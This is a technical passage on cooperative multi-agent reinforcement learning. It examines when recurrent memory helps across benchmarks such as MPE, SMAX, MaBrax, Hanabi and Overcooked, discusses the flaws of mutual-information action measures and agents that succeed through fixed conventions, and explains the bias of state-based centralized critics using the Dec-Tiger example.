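
Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents with both methods on 37 scenarios from these collections of tasks:

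- MPE: simple agents move among landmarks, in some tasks with messages.
- SMAX: units fight in a fast reimplementation of StarCraft combat tasks. V1 has fixed maps, and V2 follows a later, more random version.
- MaBrax: several agents each control part of one robot's body.
- Hanabi: card players see their partners' cards but not their own.
- Overcooked: cooks work together in a kitchen. V1 is fully observable, while V2 hides some information.

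The experiments used ten random seeds and compared recurrent with feed-forward agents trained with the same seed, scenario and algorithm. Memory counted as beneficial if the recurrent agents scored significantly higher and their actions depended on their hidden state as well as on the current observation.

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%. These were all three MPE tasks, all 12 SMAX tasks and one of the five MaBrax tasks. Hanabi and the 16 Overcooked layouts showed no significant gain.

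The results for each collection are more informative than the overall percentage, which depends heavily on how many scenarios each collection contributes. In the five layouts of Overcooked V1, every agent sees the global state, so memory cannot raise the optimal value. Without these layouts, the share is 16 of 32 scenarios, or 50%. Without any Overcooked layouts, it is 16 of 21, or 76%.

### Measuring what actions depend on

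Tessera and colleagues also measured what information helps to predict an agent's actions. Their measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two of them are:

- History–action relevance: how much an agent's memory helps to predict its action when its current observation is already known.
- Directed action information: how much a partner's past helps to predict an agent's action when the agent's own past, up to the previous step, is already known.

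Suppose a speaker sees a fair coin toss and sends the result to a listener, who must point left for heads and right for tails. If the listener points as soon as the message arrives, its current observation determines its action, so its history–action relevance is 0. The listener's own past contains nothing about the coin, but the speaker's past contains the message, so the directed action information is one bit.

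If the listener instead has to wait one step and sees a blank when it points, the values are reversed. The listener's memory provides one bit that its blank observation lacks. The speaker's past adds nothing, because the listener's own past now contains the message too.

A third measure, action–action coupling, tests whether two agents' simultaneous actions are still related after accounting for their current observations. A fourth, private information flow, tests whether a partner's history and observation help predict an agent's action when the agent's own history and observation are already known.

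For comparison, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the agents' actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if any agent's value, under any tested training method, exceeded the average for the shuffled data. The table gives the number of scenarios with each property.

| Collection | Memory beneficial | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
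|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

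MPE was the only collection in which every scenario met all four criteria, but agents still behaved differently across its three tasks. Directed action information was highest in the task where a speaker guides a listener through a narrow message channel. History–action relevance was highest where agents must spread out over landmarks without sending messages, and lowest where two agents can send each other richer messages about their goals, although memory improved the score there too.

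### Problems with the measures

The conclusions about memory depend on the scores, because history–action relevance exceeded the shuffled average in all 37 scenarios. The estimates of history–action relevance are also unreliable for feed-forward agents. These agents' action probabilities depend only on the current observation, so the true value is exactly 0, but the published estimates are often well above 0. In the MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, the estimate under IPPO is 0.46 for agents without memory and 0.02 for agents with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

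One likely cause is that observations rarely repeat exactly, so the estimator has to group similar ones. Earlier observations can then seem informative because they help distinguish the current observation from others in its group.

Private information flow is exactly 0 in every Dec-POMDP task. An agent chooses its action from its own history, with at most a private random choice, so once that history is known, nothing about a partner can improve predictions of its action. Positive estimates must come from estimation errors or from incomplete summaries of the history.

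Comparing with shuffled data does not remove these errors, because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations. The threshold is also low. If each of four independent estimates had an even chance of exceeding the shuffled average, at least one would exceed it 15 times out of 16.

Tessera and colleagues take the rise in private information flow from Overcooked V1 to V2 as evidence that the measure works, since the designers of V2 deliberately hid information from teammates. The measure may respond to that change, but it also indicated private information in one layout of V1, even though all agents in V1 see everything.

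Directed action information does not have the same basic problem. It leaves out the agent's current observation, through which a partner's earlier action can have a real influence.

### Success by convention

Earlier work had shown that agents can succeed on a popular benchmark with very little information. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained StarCraft combat agents that knew only the time step and which unit they controlled. On some maps, those trained with MAPPO did as well as agents that could see the battlefield. On all but four maps, at least one such agent learned a good policy.

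This is possible because a team can follow a fixed sequence of actions when the task is deterministic and has a fixed start. Ellis and colleagues therefore designed a new version with random starting positions and team compositions.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studies the same issue in a small prediction game. At each step, each of four agents sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. More accurate predictions give the team a higher reward.

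Some of the agents were blind: they received no observations and no record of their own actions. They still scored almost as well as the others. Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed fixed rules, and the scores fell by about half:

| | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent, blind | Feed-forward, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
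| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The agents had learned conventions. For example, if every agent always chooses action 0 and predicts action 0, all predictions are correct and no agent needs to observe anything. Even when agents could see, their actions depended little on their observations or hidden states.

In another experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that cycled through their actions, starting each episode at a random point. If a partner repeats each action three times, an agent cannot tell from the latest action alone whether the partner is about to switch, but it can tell by counting recent repetitions. Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners well, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kind of network therefore learned to use observations and memory when the task required it.

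The original policies can still be good solutions to the Dec-POMDP even though their scores collapse with new partners, because the Dec-POMDP's objective is performance with a known team. The best plan for such a team is often to agree on a convention in advance, such as a fixed meeting place in the grid task. However, the experiment shows that a high score on the original game is not evidence that the agents can infer what others will do.

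### What a missing memory gap leaves open

If recurrent and feed-forward agents score equally well, the recurrent agents may not have learned to use their memory well. A sufficiently large recurrent network can ignore its hidden state and imitate any feed-forward policy, so the best recurrent policy is never worse than the best feed-forward one. Yet in 14 of the 37 scenarios tested in 2026, the median difference favoured the feed-forward agents. In one layout of Overcooked V1, the recurrent agents scored 220 points lower, a shortfall that must come from training.

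Tessera and colleagues interpret their Hanabi results differently in their two papers. In 2025 they found that both kinds of agent scored nearly the same, and concluded that the game can be solved without using history. They noted that the agents could see the entire discard pile, which reduces what they have to remember. In 2026 the difference was only 0.279 points out of a maximum of 25, and they attributed this to the failure of IPPO and MAPPO to exploit recurrent networks. The data do not show whether the task needs no memory or the training method cannot use it.

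Another possible reason for a missing gap is that, with ten seeds, a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. In one layout of Overcooked V2, memory raised the median score by 30.6 points, but the difference was not significant.

Success without memory also does not prove that transitions are independent. In MaBrax, the agents control joints of the same body, so each one's movement affects the others, but memory helped in only one of five tasks. Tessera and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out how to move from its current joint angles and velocities. In Overcooked V1, memory is unnecessary because every agent sees the global state.

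A benefit from memory also does not show that agents affect each other's transitions, since a robot with a noisy position sensor can benefit from memory even if no other robot affects its movements. Memory may also help because a recurrent network can count steps. The theorem about local states allows policies that depend on the time step, but a feed-forward agent can use the time step only if its observation includes it. Giving the time step to agents both with and without memory could therefore remove part of the performance gap between them.

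Equal scores also do not show that either policy is optimal. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) found that none of their training methods learned to collect the large objects in experiments with recycling robots, a task that requires both robots. Because no method learned the cooperative policy, comparing their scores cannot show what information that policy needs.

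### Training with the global state

Giving the critic the global state seems harmless, since the actors do not use it. But a critic has to predict what the actors will do next, and that can depend on their histories. Let Q(h, a) be the expected future reward when the agents have the joint history h and take the joint action a, and let Q(s, a) be the corresponding estimate from a critic that sees only the state s. The state-based estimates are correct on average for the histories if

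Q(h, a) = Σ_s Pr(s | h) · Q(s, a).

Lyu and colleagues prove that this equation can fail. Two histories can lead to the same belief about the state while the policies prescribe different later actions after each. The left-hand side then differs between the two histories while the right-hand side stays the same.

They illustrate the error with a version of Dec-Tiger that ends when an agent opens a door. Both agents listen twice. Each then opens the door that is more likely to be safe given what it heard, or a random door if it heard the tiger once on each side. The two rounds of listening give a total reward of −4 and the final step gives −12.175 on average, so the policy's expected value is −16.175.

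The state records only where the tiger is, so it is the same at all three steps, and a state-based critic cannot distinguish the first round of listening from the second. Since the agents listen at two of the three steps, the critic estimates value as if they listened with probability 2/3 whenever the tiger is in that position. That implies an average of three rounds of listening instead of two, for a value of −6 − 12.175 = −18.175.

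The error is much larger after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. They will then almost certainly open the correct door, which is worth 19.93 on average. Listening once more first is worth 17.93, although Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 because they omit the penalty for listening. The state-based critic still estimates −18.175. The critic cannot credit listening for the information it provides. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) concludes that agents trained this way would open a door immediately.

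A state-based critic can be accurate when the agents do not need their histories. If the robots in the grid meeting task follow local-state policies, the global state and the time step determine their actions, so a critic given both can calculate the correct value. State-based critics also did best on many of the StarCraft maps that Lyu and colleagues tested, where agents see most of what matters and the state is a compact summary. Good results on such tasks helped make these critics popular, but they do not show that the method works when agents must gather information.

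A critic that takes both the history and the state as input avoids the bias, because

Q(h, a) = Σ_s Pr(s | h) · Q(h, s, a)

always holds. The extra information does make individual updates noisier. In an example by Lyu and colleagues, a barista does not know whether a customer wants coffee or tea and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea is worth 0 on average. A critic that knows the customer's preference instead reports 1 or −1, and the actor has to average over these values. In practice, critics with both inputs often did best anyway, because their values were easier to learn.

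Central information also does not prevent poor joint conventions. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the critics are accurate, a critic given all agents' histories produces the same average update for each actor as one given only that actor's history. They tested both in a one-step game where the best pair of actions earns 11 but a mismatch can earn -30. With either critic, the agents settled on a safer pair that earns 5. The central critic learned that the best pair was worth 11, but each actor's update still averaged over its partner's current behaviour.

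The bias of a state-based critic occasionally helped. In a task where two agents push a box to either of two targets, agents trained with this critic learned to push it to the distant target, worth 100, while those trained with history-only critics pushed it to the nearer one, worth 10. But when success depends on gathering information, the same bias can hide the value of memory. If agents never learn to gather information, they have nothing useful to remember, so recurrent and feed-forward versions may score the same even though the best policy needs memory.
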